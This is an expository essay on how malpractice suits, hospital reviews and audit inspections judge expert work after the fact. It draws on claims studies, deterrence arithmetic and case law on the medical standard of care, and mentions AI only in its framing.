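# Judging expert work after the fact: malpractice liability and outcome review, and whether they can check AI

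## How later judgment is supposed to discipline experts

An after-the-fact check is any procedure that judges expert work once it is finished, such as a patient's lawsuit against a surgeon, a hospital's inquiry into a death, or a regulator's inspection of an audit that an accounting firm signed months earlier. Such checks exist because the people who pay for expert work, or rely on it, often cannot tell whether it is good when they receive it. Doctors and auditors have worked under these checks long enough for researchers to measure some of the effects, and those findings are a natural starting point for asking whether the same checks could govern the work of artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

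### Work the buyer cannot judge

People who rely on an expert often cannot tell whether the work was done well. If a radiologist reports nothing wrong on a chest scan and a tumour turns up eighteen months later, the patient still cannot tell whether the radiologist missed it or whether nobody could have seen it at the time. An investor sees the auditor's signed opinion on a company's accounts, but the working papers, which record what the auditor tested and found, stay with the audit firm. A bad clause in a supply contract does the lawyer's client no damage unless she and the supplier fall out, and if she then loses in court, a better lawyer might have lost too.

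Economists call work of this kind a credence good, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973 for goods whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) describes medical and legal advice as the classic examples, because even a client who knows exactly which service she got often cannot tell whether a cheaper one would have been enough.

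*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can cheat a customer. He may undertreat, by giving a simple remedy when the case needs a complex one; overtreat, by doing the reverse; or overcharge, by doing the small job and billing for the large one. Which of these a dishonest expert chooses depends on what the customer can check afterwards. Suppose a car owner pays only if the car runs, but cannot see what the mechanic did. Undertreatment earns the mechanic nothing, and real overtreatment costs him parts and labour, so he makes the minor repair and bills for a major one. If the owner asks for the old parts back, that fraud fails, and the mechanic may instead replace a part that had nothing wrong with it.

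There is some evidence that buyers' ignorance matters in medicine as well as car repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person's chance of having one of seven major operations was a third higher than that of physicians and their families. This is consistent with doctors overtreating patients who cannot judge their advice, although doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery.

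Markets can keep experts honest in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. The expert who diagnoses the fault must be able to repair it so much more cheaply than anyone else that the customer stays. The customer must also be able to verify which treatment he got, or have a legal claim if the treatment was too cheap to work. Every earlier model they reviewed took one of those last two protections for granted. The theory therefore assumes a working check, which is reasonable for car repair because the customer can tell whether the engine starts. But a patient may die despite excellent care or recover despite poor care, so someone has to look beyond the result, which is weak evidence about the doctor.

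### Three kinds of check

The best-known check is the malpractice suit, in which an injured person claims money from a professional. Such claims usually rest on negligence, the failure to take the care the law requires, and the claimant has to prove four things. For the patient with the missed tumour they run as follows:

- *Duty.* The radiologist had taken on the reading of her scan and therefore owed her care.
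- *Breach.* The reading fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and care against which a court measures a professional.
- *Causation.* A correct reading would have led to a better result.
- *Damage.* She suffered a loss for which money can compensate.

A claim fails if any one of these is missing. If the radiologist barely glances at a scan that shows nothing, he has breached his duty, but nobody can sue him for it. The lawyer's client must also prove causation, which means showing that a better clause would have changed how her dispute ended.

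*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) gives malpractice liability three functions: compensating patients injured by negligence, doing corrective justice between the two parties, and deterring negligence. Deterrence here means the effect of an expected later penalty on how carefully someone works now. A commentary on that review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), adds that a suit gives an injured patient a voice against a powerful institution and can reveal facts about what happened to her. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* notes that some patients may sue just to find out whether anyone was negligent.

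Hospitals also investigate harm themselves, to learn from it. Studdert and Mello (2019), in *In From the Cold?*, trace the modern effort to *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which estimated that preventable events in American hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year. The institute urged hospitals to copy aviation and nuclear power, where staff report errors without fear of blame and investigators look for causes that arose well before the final mistake. If a nurse gives the wrong drug, hospital investigators using this approach ask why two drugs came in near-identical vials.

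This is hard to reconcile with malpractice lawsuits, because investigators need staff to speak candidly and a claimant's lawyer can use what they say. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the threat of malpractice suits discouraged people from disclosing errors and so hindered safety. Studdert and Mello agree that the tension exists but think the patient-safety movement exaggerated it and, in doing so, overlooked what courts and licensing boards could contribute.

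Inspection of finished work is meant to assure the public of its quality. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its *Basics of Inspections* describes the aims as assessing, communicating and driving improvement in audit quality. PCAOB staff reviewed more than 900 audits at over 230 firms in 2024, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). They select completed audits, partly by risk and partly at random, then read the working papers and interview the people who did the work. An inspection can take place without a complaint or financial loss, and it does not award compensation.

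Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *Law, Public Enforcement of*, use the question of who holds the information to explain why an investor would need a public inspector when a patient can sue privately. When victims know who hurt them, a right to damages gives them a reason to come forward with what they know. When they don't know, or the culprit is hard to find, public investigators have to search. A patient at least knows who read her scan, whereas an investor who owns shares in a badly audited company may not know that anything is wrong.

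### Judging the result or judging the work

Outcome review judges an expert's work by what happened afterwards, while process review judges how the expert did it, given what they could have known at the time. Malpractice suits use both. An injury prompts the suit, and the court must then decide whether the conduct was careless. A hospital's inquiry also starts from harm and then examines how it came about.

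PCAOB inspection is almost purely a review of process. Its most serious ordinary finding, a Part I.A deficiency, is that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still be right, but according to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors often cannot tell, because they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's books or management. *Understanding the PCAOB's Latest Inspection Results*, by the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the audit profession, reports that only 0.8% of inspections from 2009 to 2021 led a company to restate its accounts. The CAQ offers this figure as reassurance, but it is weaker reassurance than it looks, because a company restates only when somebody finds the error, and inspectors are poorly placed to find it.

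Economists who study law enforcement draw a parallel distinction. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The state can fine the firm for the tank, or wait and fine it for a spill. Either fine can deter equally well if the state sets it correctly, but the fine for the tank can be much smaller because it has to match only the expected harm. The smaller fine is an advantage when the firm could not pay for a whole spill, or when the people running it dislike large risks. But the harm from an actual spill is often easier to measure than the harm a bad tank might cause. Ease of detection can favor either approach. An inspector may find a rusty tank more readily than a leak at sea, whereas a driver who has crashed is easier to catch than one who was only speeding.

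The hard part of reviewing an expert's process is knowing what a good process looks like. Reviewing outcomes is easier, but outcomes depend partly on luck. If a surgeon skips a precaution and the patient recovers anyway, a reviewer who sees only the outcome can't tell that surgeon from a careful one.

### When care pays

How strongly a check deters can be written as a short inequality. Suppose an expert can take some extra care that costs him *c* in time and forgone fees. Let *D* be the penalty if a court holds him liable. Harm follows with probability *h0* if he skips the care and *h1* if he takes it. Once harm has occurred, a court holds him liable with probability *q0* if he was careless and *q1* if he was careful. Carelessness then costs him *D × h0 × q0* on average, and care costs him *c + D × h1 × q1*. Taking care is the cheaper course when

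*c < D(h0q0 − h1q1)*.

Suppose a surgeon can spend $2,000 of her own money on more thorough preparation for an operation, which cuts the chance of a serious injury from 2% to 1%. An injury costs the patient $500,000, and a court that finds the surgeon liable awards the same sum. The extra preparation prevents $5,000 of expected harm (1% of $500,000) for $2,000, so she ought to do it.

If courts detect carelessness perfectly, *q0* is 1 and *q1* is 0. The right-hand side is $500,000 × 2%, or $10,000, which is five times the cost of care. It is also double the harm that care prevents, because the careless surgeon pays for every injury, including the half that would have happened anyway. If courts also applied the causation requirement perfectly, she would not pay for that half. *q0* would fall to one half and the incentive to $5,000, still well above the cost of care.

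Now suppose a careless surgeon who injures a patient has a 3% chance of being held liable, and a careful surgeon who injures one has a 0.5% chance. A surgeon's expected penalty per operation is $300 if she is careless and $25 if she is careful, so liability gives her a $275 incentive to take care. Skimping on care saves her $2,000, so she will skimp if money is all that motivates her.

The numbers are invented, but their direction is plausible. *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* reports that only a small fraction of real injuries lead to a paid claim and that many invalid claims succeed. A penalty that comes years after the operation deters even less.

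For the surgeon to prepare with *q1* left at 0.5%, liability would have to follow just over 20% of careless injuries, about seven times the rate assumed. Alternatively, the penalty *D* would have to exceed $3.6 million for a $500,000 injury. Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of catching the offender, and the economist Gary Becker added in 1968 that very high fines let the state save money on detection. But Polinsky and Shavell point out that people cannot pay more than they own, and that a rare, enormous penalty is a heavy burden on anyone who dislikes risk. A careful surgeon whom a court wrongly blames would also face a penalty seven times the original size.

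Process review is cheaper in theory. If inspectors examined one operation in ten and could always tell good preparation from poor, a penalty of a little over $20,000 would be enough to deter poor preparation. This result depends on the inspectors' judgement.

Mistakes in either direction weaken the incentive. Polinsky and Shavell show this for an offender who is detected with probability *p* and faces a fine of *f*. If the authorities wrongly clear the guilty at rate *εA* and wrongly convict the innocent at rate *εC*, the offence is worthwhile only when the gain from it exceeds *(1 − εA − εC)pf*. When both error rates are 10%, the deterrent falls by a fifth. Wrongful convictions also drive people out of useful work and give those who stay a reason to take wasteful precautions that merely look good afterwards. Spending money to reduce error can therefore be worthwhile, a problem that Kaplow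 and Shavell (1994) study in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the inequality. First, its probabilities have to be the ones the expert believes. Sage and Underhill observe that physicians get their ideas of liability from rumour, anecdote and insurance premiums, and seldom from data, so a court could become more accurate without any doctor noticing. Second, the inequality leaves out some of the surgeon's motives. Doctors also care about their patients, their mastery of the work and their reputations, and Sage and Underhill warn that financial threats may crowd out such motives. Many surgeons would prepare properly for an incentive of $275, or for none. Mello and colleagues found no association between liability risk and quality of care in most of the 37 studies they reviewed. One would expect this if the incentive were as weak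 as in the invented case, but also if doctors were already careful for other reasons.

### What a check needs

Later judgment can discipline experts only if four conditions are met. The first is a *trigger* that brings the work to a reviewer's attention. If injured patients never learn that their care was poor, *q0* is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters. An inspectorate supplies its own trigger by choosing which files to review.

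Reviewers need a *standard* of conduct, since without one they can see that a patient died but cannot say what the surgeon should have done. Courts do not need one under strict liability, which makes the person who causes harm pay whether or not he was at fault. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, the court then has to measure only the harm, whereas under fault-based liability it must decide what proper conduct was and whether the defendant met that standard.

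A *competent reviewer* has to apply the standard. Laypeople cannot easily grade expert work, for much the same reason that they cannot do it themselves. A reviewer who cannot tell careful work from careless work brings *q0* and *q1* closer together. If both are 3%, the surgeon's incentive falls from $275 to $150, and the remaining $150 exists only because care makes injuries rarer.

Last, *someone who can change how the work gets done has to feel the consequence*. When an insurer pays the damages, the surgeon's own *D* shrinks to higher premiums, days lost to the case and harm to her reputation. A no-blame hospital review imposes no penalty, but the consequence still has to reach whoever can change the labels on the vials.

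## Deciding which work to review

No institution can review every operation or every audit. In a hospital, a review usually starts in one of four ways. A patient complains or sues. A death or serious complication prompts an inquiry, whether or not anyone complains. A nurse reports a near miss, which is an error that somebody caught in time or that happened to do no harm, such as drawing up the wrong drug but reading the label just before the injection. A reviewer picks records at random, regardless of how the patients fared.

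A claim depends on a patient who suspects that something went wrong and thinks it worth pursuing. An inquiry into a bad outcome depends on harm that appears while the hospital is still looking for it. Near-miss reports involve no injury to compensate, but they depend on staff who notice errors and are willing to admit them. Random selection avoids these gaps, but reviewers have to read many ordinary records to find one that shows a problem. The best evidence is about claims, because researchers can compare them with hospital records.

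### Negligence that never becomes a claim

The Harvard Medical Practice Study examined hospital care in New York State in 1984. As part of that study, *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues, 1991; reprinted in the Congressional Record, 1995) matched about 30,000 randomly chosen hospital records with the state's files on malpractice claims. Nurses and records staff first screened each record for 18 warning signs of injury. Two physicians then read each of the roughly 7,800 records with at least one sign and decided separately whether treatment had injured the patient and, if so, whether the care had fallen below that of an average practitioner. A third physician settled disagreements. The physicians found 1,133 injuries and judged that negligence had caused 280 of them. The team looked for claims only after this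 review was finished.

Eight of the 280 patients (2.9%) had made a malpractice claim. Each record stood for a different number of patients statewide, and when Localio and colleagues adjusted for this, the rate fell to 1.53%. Because there were only eight cases, the confidence interval is wide, from 0 to 3.2%.

In the same study, there were about 27,000 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims statewide, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. The share of negligently injured patients who sued is far smaller than the one in eight this ratio suggests, because most of the claims came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

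New York was a litigious state, and 1984 fell in a period when claims were surging. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) therefore repeated the study with 14,700 records from 1992 in two less litigious states. Reviewers found 161 negligent injuries, and 97% of those patients had not sued. The team estimated that 2.5% of all negligent injuries led to a claim, and 3.8% of those that caused significant or major disability.

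Minor injuries only partly explain why patients injured by negligence don't file claims. Localio and colleagues looked at New York cases with strong or certain evidence of negligence in which they could also judge the disability. They estimated that about 5,400 of these patients statewide had a moderate to severe disability. Many had probably lost wages, since over half were under 70.

Patients who sue differ from those who could sue but don't. In Colorado, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues compared 109 negligently injured patients who made no claim with 256 patients who made one. The non-claimants were 60 years old on average and the claimants 41. Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves older Americans, covered 58% of the non-claimants and 16% of the claimants. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had checked whether negligence had caused the claimants' injuries, but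 lawyers' fees are a plausible reason for the gap. American malpractice lawyers usually take a share of the award, and lost earnings make up a large part of many awards. A retired woman injured by a negligent operation has no salary to lose, so her case may cost more to bring than it would recover. If so, patients' lost income helps determine which doctors' work is reviewed.

### How accurate the claims are

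The Harvard researchers also found that few of the claims patients did bring involved negligence. Of the 47 claims they could match to a hospital stay in the sample, only 8 concerned an injury that the physicians had attributed to negligence. In Utah and Colorado, the same was true of 4 of 18 claims, and in another 10 the reviewers found no injury from treatment. Advocates of limits on lawsuits have relied heavily on the New York result.

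Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, argues that the study cannot support that conclusion. Its physicians looked for injuries in hospital records and judged the quality of care only after they had found one. They never reviewed 12 of the 47 claims because the records showed none of the 18 warning signs. Five of those 12 patients alleged that a doctor had missed a diagnosis at an earlier outpatient visit. If a hospital properly treats a cancer that someone else overlooked for a year, its records will show nothing wrong. The Harvard team itself told the state that the negligent share of claims would rise from 17% to about half if 17 doubtful cases proved to be negligent. However, Studdert, Thomas and colleagues cite a ten-year follow-up of 46 New York cases, in which the reviewers' verdicts on negligence closely matched those of the insurers' experts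 in all but three.

Samples of 18 and 47 claims are too small to settle this. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) started from the claims instead. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, using the insurer's whole file as well as the medical records. About 3% of the claims involved no injury. Among the rest, the reviewers found no medical error in 37%. Patients received money in 73% of the claims with an error and 28% of those without one. The share of claims paid rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, from 19% where the reviewer saw little or no sign of error to 84% where the reviewer was virtually certain of it.

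By these figures, about four in five paid claims involved an error, but so did more than a third of unpaid claims. A payment is therefore fairly good evidence of an error, while nonpayment is poor evidence that there was none.

However, the reviewers knew how each claim had ended, and a reviewer who knows that an insurer paid may be more likely to find a mistake. That would make the system look more accurate than it is. An older study by Taragin, Willett and colleagues (1992) avoids this problem by using assessments that a New Jersey insurer made early in each of 8,231 cases. Patients received payment in 91% of the cases that the insurer thought indefensible and 21% of those it thought defensible. But the insurer also used these assessments to decide when to settle, which partly explains the 91%.

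The share of claims without merit is still uncertain. Studdert, Mello and colleagues report that estimates in earlier studies ranged from 40% to 80%. Their own estimate of 37% deserves more weight than the Harvard figure, because their reviewers examined far more claims and had more evidence about each.

Claims that involved no medical error were similar to those that did in the type of care and the severity of the injury. The researchers took this as a sign that patients and their lawyers often can't tell what happened until a lawsuit gives them access to the facts. If so, letting patients find out means accepting some baseless claims.

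Lawsuits are also a slow and expensive way to review work. The average claim closed five years after the injury, and one in three took six years or more. For every dollar paid to patients, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts, courts and other overhead. Disputes over genuine errors accounted for 78% of that overhead, so screening out baseless claims would leave most of it in place. The physicians who reviewed the claims for the study needed only 1.6 hours per file on average, although they could use the evidence already gathered in the litigation.

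### A thousand negligent injuries

Malpractice claims can miss nearly all negligence and still be resolved fairly accurately, because the two findings have different denominators. The Harvard and Utah-Colorado studies show how many negligent injuries lead to claims, while the closed-claims study shows how claims are resolved once patients file them. Insurers could pay every valid claim and reject every invalid one even if 98% of negligently injured patients never filed a claim.

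The table below shows how many of 1,000 negligent injuries would lead to a claim, and how many would lead to a payment. It combines each study's claim rate with the 73% payment rate from the closed claims.

| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient makes no claim | 985 | 975 |
| Patient claims but receives nothing | 4 | 7 |
| Patient claims and receives payment | 11 | 18 |

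These numbers are rough. The payment rate comes from other places and mostly later years, and from a sample in which payment was probably more common than in the country as a whole. It also refers to medical error, which is close to negligence but not identical. The claim rates have wide margins of error, but even at the upper end, more than 950 of the 1,000 patients make no claim.

These figures don't show how many unfounded claims are filed alongside the valid ones. If the proportion is the same as in the closed-claims study, New York's 15 valid claims come with about 9 unfounded ones, and insurers pay 2 or 3 of those. If the Harvard reviewers were right about their 47 claims, the 15 come with more than 90 unfounded ones, and at the same 28% payment rate insurers pay about 26 of those. Payments to patients whose doctors did nothing wrong would then outnumber payments to victims of negligence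 by more than two to one.

The example of the surgeon who saves $2,000 by skimping on preparation used an invented 3% chance of liability for a careless injury. In the New York figures, that chance is 1.1%. The figures also imply that a careful surgeon who injures a patient has about a 0.2% chance of paying. Together, these rates reduce the incentive to prepare from $275 to about $100. For serious injuries in Utah and Colorado, the chance of liability for a careless injury is 2.8%, close to the invented figure. With either state's or region's rate, the incentive is far less than the $2,000 the surgeon saves.

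A malpractice claim is still a useful place to start looking for negligence, despite its gaps. Even by the Harvard team's strict count, negligent injuries occurred in about 1% of the New York hospital stays but accounted for 17% of the claims. The team told the state that a claim might be "an efficient screen" for negligence. Baker thinks this is hard to reconcile with the team's later suggestion that the legal system is erratic.

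### Careless work that turns out well

A hospital can review every death and serious complication without waiting for a patient to sue. This covers elderly and poor patients as well as those with good lawyers. But a review that starts from harm still misses most careless work, because most of it does no harm.

Suppose surgeons at a large hospital perform 10,000 operations and skimp on the preparation for 1,000 of them. As before, skimping raises the chance of a serious injury from 1% to 2%. The careless operations then produce 20 injuries and the careful ones 90. If the hospital investigates all 110 injuries, and its reviewers never make a mistake, they will find 20 careless operations and miss the other 980. They will also spend most of their time reviewing careful operations.

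Outcomes are just as poor a guide to how careful an individual surgeon is. A surgeon who skimps on preparation for all 50 of her operations in a year has a 36% chance of injuring nobody, compared with 61% for a colleague who prepares properly every time. A year without an injury is therefore weak evidence of care, and a surgeon who skimps and injures nobody may conclude that the preparation was unnecessary.

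The Harvard study shows how much work it takes to find negligence by looking for bad outcomes. Its outcome trigger, a list of 18 warning signs, flagged about a quarter of all the records. Physicians had done roughly 17,000 readings by the time they settled their disagreements, and they found 280 negligent injuries, or one for about every 60 readings.

The random sample of patients did not solve the problem of harmless carelessness either. The physicians judged care only where they had found an injury, so the study measured how often negligence injured patients in hospital. Doctors were probably careless much more often than that. To measure how often, reviewers would have to judge the care in ordinary records where nothing had gone wrong.

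### Random samples and risky cases

If the hospital's reviewers picked 110 of the 10,000 operations at random, they would expect to find about 11 careless ones, fewer than the 20 they would find by investigating every injury. But they could estimate how common skimping is across the whole hospital, which they can't do from the injuries alone. The sample is small, so the estimate would be crude, roughly 10% give or take 6 percentage points.

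The Harvard researchers also used random samples to estimate statewide rates. In *Incidence of adverse events and negligence in hospitalized patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) estimated that treatment injured patients in 3.7% of New York hospital stays and that 27.6% of those injuries were due to negligence. The parallel study, *Incidence and types of adverse events and negligent care in Utah and Colorado*, found injuries in 2.9% of stays and attributed about 30% of them to negligence. Nobody could have worked out these rates from lawsuits alone. But a random sample must be large to catch rare errors. When 1% of stays involve a negligent injury, a reviewer who reads 110 random records has about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

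Reviewers can find more faults by looking where faults are common. *Nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (Leape et al., 1991) found that negligence caused 75% of injuries from diagnostic mishaps and 70% of injuries in emergency rooms, but only 17% of injuries during surgery. A hospital that wanted to catch as much negligence as possible with a few reviewers would start with its emergency room.

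Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 operations were emergencies, and that surgeons skimped on 600 of those and on 400 of the other 8,000. Reviewers who used all 110 of their reviews on emergencies would find about 33 careless operations, three times as many as in a random sample. But if the hospital then announced that its surgeons skimp 30% of the time, it would be overstating the true rate of 10% threefold. The announced rate would also rise whenever the reviewers got better at guessing where to look, even if the surgeons' work hadn't changed. Similarly, the PCAOB chooses which audits to inspect partly by risk, so the share it finds deficient can't be taken as the share of all audits that are deficient.

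The reviewers can estimate the overall rate if they know how large each group is and sample at random within it. If they review 55 emergencies and 55 other operations, they would expect to find skimping in about 30% of the emergencies and 5% of the others. Emergencies make up a fifth of all operations, so the overall rate is a fifth of 30% plus four-fifths of 5%, which is 10%. They would catch about 19 careless operations, compared with 33 if all 110 were emergencies.

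## Choosing the standard: professional custom or reasonable care

A reviewer needs a standard to judge a case against. The physicians in the Harvard study asked whether care had fallen below that of an average practitioner, which is close to the test American courts have traditionally used for doctors. Under the courts' test, the standard of care is the profession's custom, meaning what its members ordinarily do in the circumstances. If most surgeons skip the $2,000 of extra preparation in the earlier example, a surgeon who skips it has met the standard, even though the preparation would prevent $5,000 of harm.

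### Why doctors set their own standard

Most defendants can't rely on custom in this way. In the leading American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast lost two of the barges in a gale. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. In an ordinary negligence case, following custom is evidence of care, but the court can still find the defendant careless.

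American doctors were once subject to the same rule. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, writes that courts exempted them as their social standing rose during the twentieth century. One of the two main justifications he finds is that jurors cannot judge medical work. A juror can see why a tug needs a radio. She can't tell whether a radiologist should have ordered a second scan, but she can follow testimony that most radiologists would have ordered one. A court that defers to custom therefore replaces a question about medicine with one about what doctors do. Courts generally treat lawyers and other professionals the same way, for the same reason.

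The other justification for deferring to custom is that doctors put their patients first. In 1985 the Arizona Supreme Court used this to explain why doctors could set their own standard and car engineers could not. Peters thinks the argument is out of date. In studies he cites, cardiologists who perform invasive procedures recommended them far more often than those who don't, and doctors who owned a laboratory or X-ray facility ordered more of its tests. The theory of credence goods predicts this kind of overtreatment. If most of a specialty overtreats, a court that defers to custom will approve the overtreatment.

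The worry about jurors is easier to test, because researchers can ask independent physicians to rate cases that juries have decided. In the studies Peters summarises, patients won only about half the cases the physicians thought they should win, and 10% to 20% of the cases the physicians rated as weak. Physicians who review the same case disagree with each other 25% to 30% of the time. Jurors therefore seem to favour the doctor when they are unsure. However, most claims settle before trial, and many of these juries had instructions to defer to custom, so the studies don't directly show how juries behave without such instructions.

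### When doctors disagree

A profession often has no single custom. In 1954 John Bolam, a patient with depression, received electroconvulsive therapy at an English hospital. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and did not restrain him, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors would have used the relaxant, but others thought the drug was too dangerous. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

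Many American courts make a similar allowance for a "respectable minority" of practitioners, or for "two schools of thought". The justification is again the jury's ignorance. In a 1953 case under Pennsylvania law, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim because the expert witnesses disagreed about the best treatment and a lay jury would have had to decide which of them was right.

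Courts then have to decide how large a minority must be. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992) that a treatment needs the support of a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals, but did not set a number. The Texas Supreme Court rejected any test based on the number of supporters in *Hood v. Phillips* (1977), which concerned a surgeon who treated emphysema by removing a small organ in the neck. The court asked instead what a reasonable and prudent doctor would have done.

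A rule that is generous to minority medical opinion protects doctors who have good reasons to disagree with their colleagues, but it also means that a patient can lose whenever the defence finds enough reputable experts to support what the doctor did, whether or not they are right. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set a limit on this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with breathing difficulties, suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether leaving him without one would have been negligent, and the experts disagreed about that.

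The Lords held that a judge need not accept a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. This is a form of process review applied to the witnesses. A judge with no medical training can still notice that an expert has ignored an obvious risk. But an expert can be logical and wrong, and the Lords expected judges to reject professional opinion only rarely. They accepted it in Bolitho's case, and his family lost.

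### A court that overruled the profession

The Washington Supreme Court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same ophthalmologists for years about trouble with her contact lenses. By the time they measured her eye pressure, she was 32 and had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people of that age had the disease. The court still held the defendants negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and it quoted *The T.J. Hooper*.

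The decision looks right for Helling, since a test lasting a few minutes could have saved her sight, but less obviously right for other patients. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 people under 40 to find one case. Suppose, using invented figures, that each test cost $10 and gave a false alarm in 1% of healthy patients. Finding one case would then cost $250,000 in tests, and about 250 healthy people would need further examinations. Some of them might receive treatment they did not need. The court considered the cost and risk of a single test but not the cost of following up false alarms.

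The ophthalmologists had a reason for their custom, and the court was badly placed to weigh it because it saw one blind patient and none of the 25,000. Early detection of glaucoma may still have been worth the money. Washington's legislature passed a law in 1975 that seemed intended to restore deference to the profession, but the state's Supreme Court later held that *Helling* had survived it.

*The T.J. Hooper* was an easier case because the judge could understand the benefit of a radio about as well as a tug captain could, and a tug could use the same receiver on every voyage.

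### Local and national custom

A court that defers to custom must also decide whose custom to use. In the nineteenth century, American courts began to compare a doctor with others in the same or a similar community, so a village doctor did not have to match the surgeons of a city hospital. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) explains that the traditional locality rule required doctors to follow local practices and required patients who sued to find local doctors to testify about those practices. The testimony requirement could defeat a good claim, because few doctors in a small town want to testify against a colleague.

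Better training and communications weakened the case for local standards. Massachusetts's highest court abandoned the locality rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford had given a patient eight milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic, the usual dose there, but doctors in Boston, about fifty miles away, used five or less. Other states have kept versions of the rule. In *Martineau v. McKenzie-Willamette Medical Center* (2022), an Oregon court quoted a state law that still compares a physician with careful physicians in his own community "or a similar community".

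States replaced local with national standards at different times, so Frakes could study how medical practice changed when they did. He compared how often doctors in each state used various treatments and tests with the national rates. After a state adopted a national standard, the gap between its rates and the national ones shrank by 30% to 50%. For example, if surgeons in a state performed an operation on 30 of every 1,000 patients and the national rate was 20, the state's rate would fall to between 25 and 27.

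This is good evidence that doctors respond to the standard by which courts will judge them. It doesn't show that their work improved, since the national norm may be too high or too low. Some of the change may also have come from different doctors moving in. Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2017) proposed that doctors are drawn to places where the law favours their kind of medicine. They tested this with data from 1977 to 2005 and found that the proportion of surgeons among practising physicians changed when states moved from local to national custom.

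### Higher standards and smaller awards

Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, looked for effects of malpractice law on the quality of care. They used hospital discharge records from a national survey and clinically validated quality measures modelled on those of a federal health research agency. Their method relies on the fact that a move to a national standard requires more of doctors where local care is worse than the national norm and allows them to do less where it is better.

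They found evidence that quality may improve when the law raises the standard of care. They found no evidence that it declines when the law lowers the standard, or when states cap the damages a jury can award for losses such as pain and suffering.

The result for caps fits the inequality for when care pays. A cap reduces the penalty *D* but does not change the standard. At the New York claim rates, a cap that halved every award would cut the surgeon's incentive to prepare from about $100 to $50, both far less than the $2,000 she saves by skimping.

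A new standard changes which conduct a court will call careless. At these claim rates, that change should not affect the surgeon's finances much either, so the improvement that Frakes and Jena found probably has some other cause as well. The standard may give doctors information. A doctor who learns that courts expect a particular test also learns that her peers elsewhere consider it good care, and her hospital may add the test to its protocols. She may also overestimate her chance of being sued. Care did not get worse where the law became less demanding, which suggests that doctors who already gave better care had reasons for it other than the law.

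This evidence would be stronger if states had changed their laws at random. Frakes and Jena say only that quality "may improve", and failing to find a decline does not rule out a small one. Discharge records also contain little about careless work that did no visible harm. Still, the findings suggest that a legislature seeking better care should focus more on the standard than on the size of awards.

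### Section 5: what peers regard as competent

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which summarise judge-made law and often nudge it in a direction the institute prefers. Courts often follow them but don't have to. On 21 May 2024, the institute's members approved a volume on medical malpractice, part of the *Restatement of the Law Third*. Section 5 defines the standard as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.

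UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a supplement for law students, describes this as a "reasonable physician" standard that custom informs but does not determine. That fairly summarizes the role of custom, but the drafters deliberately left the word "reasonable" out of the definition. Peters, who advised them and supports section 5, believes they feared that jurors would invent their own medical norms. He would have accepted the word and sees little practical difference, because a patient would still need an expert to testify that the doctor fell below the standard.

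The definition therefore doesn't go nearly as far as *The T.J. Hooper*. Under section 5, a patient can win by showing that doctors themselves regard a common practice as incompetent, for example because the evidence now counts against it and most of them have been slow to change, but not merely by persuading a jury that the whole profession is wrong. Barbara Helling would probably lose, unless she could find ophthalmologists who thought that competent care required testing patients under 40.

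The drafters' supporting comments drew more opposition than the definition. An early draft treated custom as "at least presumptively establishing the standard of care". Peters expected lawyers for doctors to object to the retreat from custom, but most of the opposition came from the patients' side, which thought the draft still gave custom too much weight. Under a compromise in January 2024, the drafters removed the presumption. The comments still describe prevailing practices as usually competent, but one example makes clear that a patient can challenge an obsolete custom.

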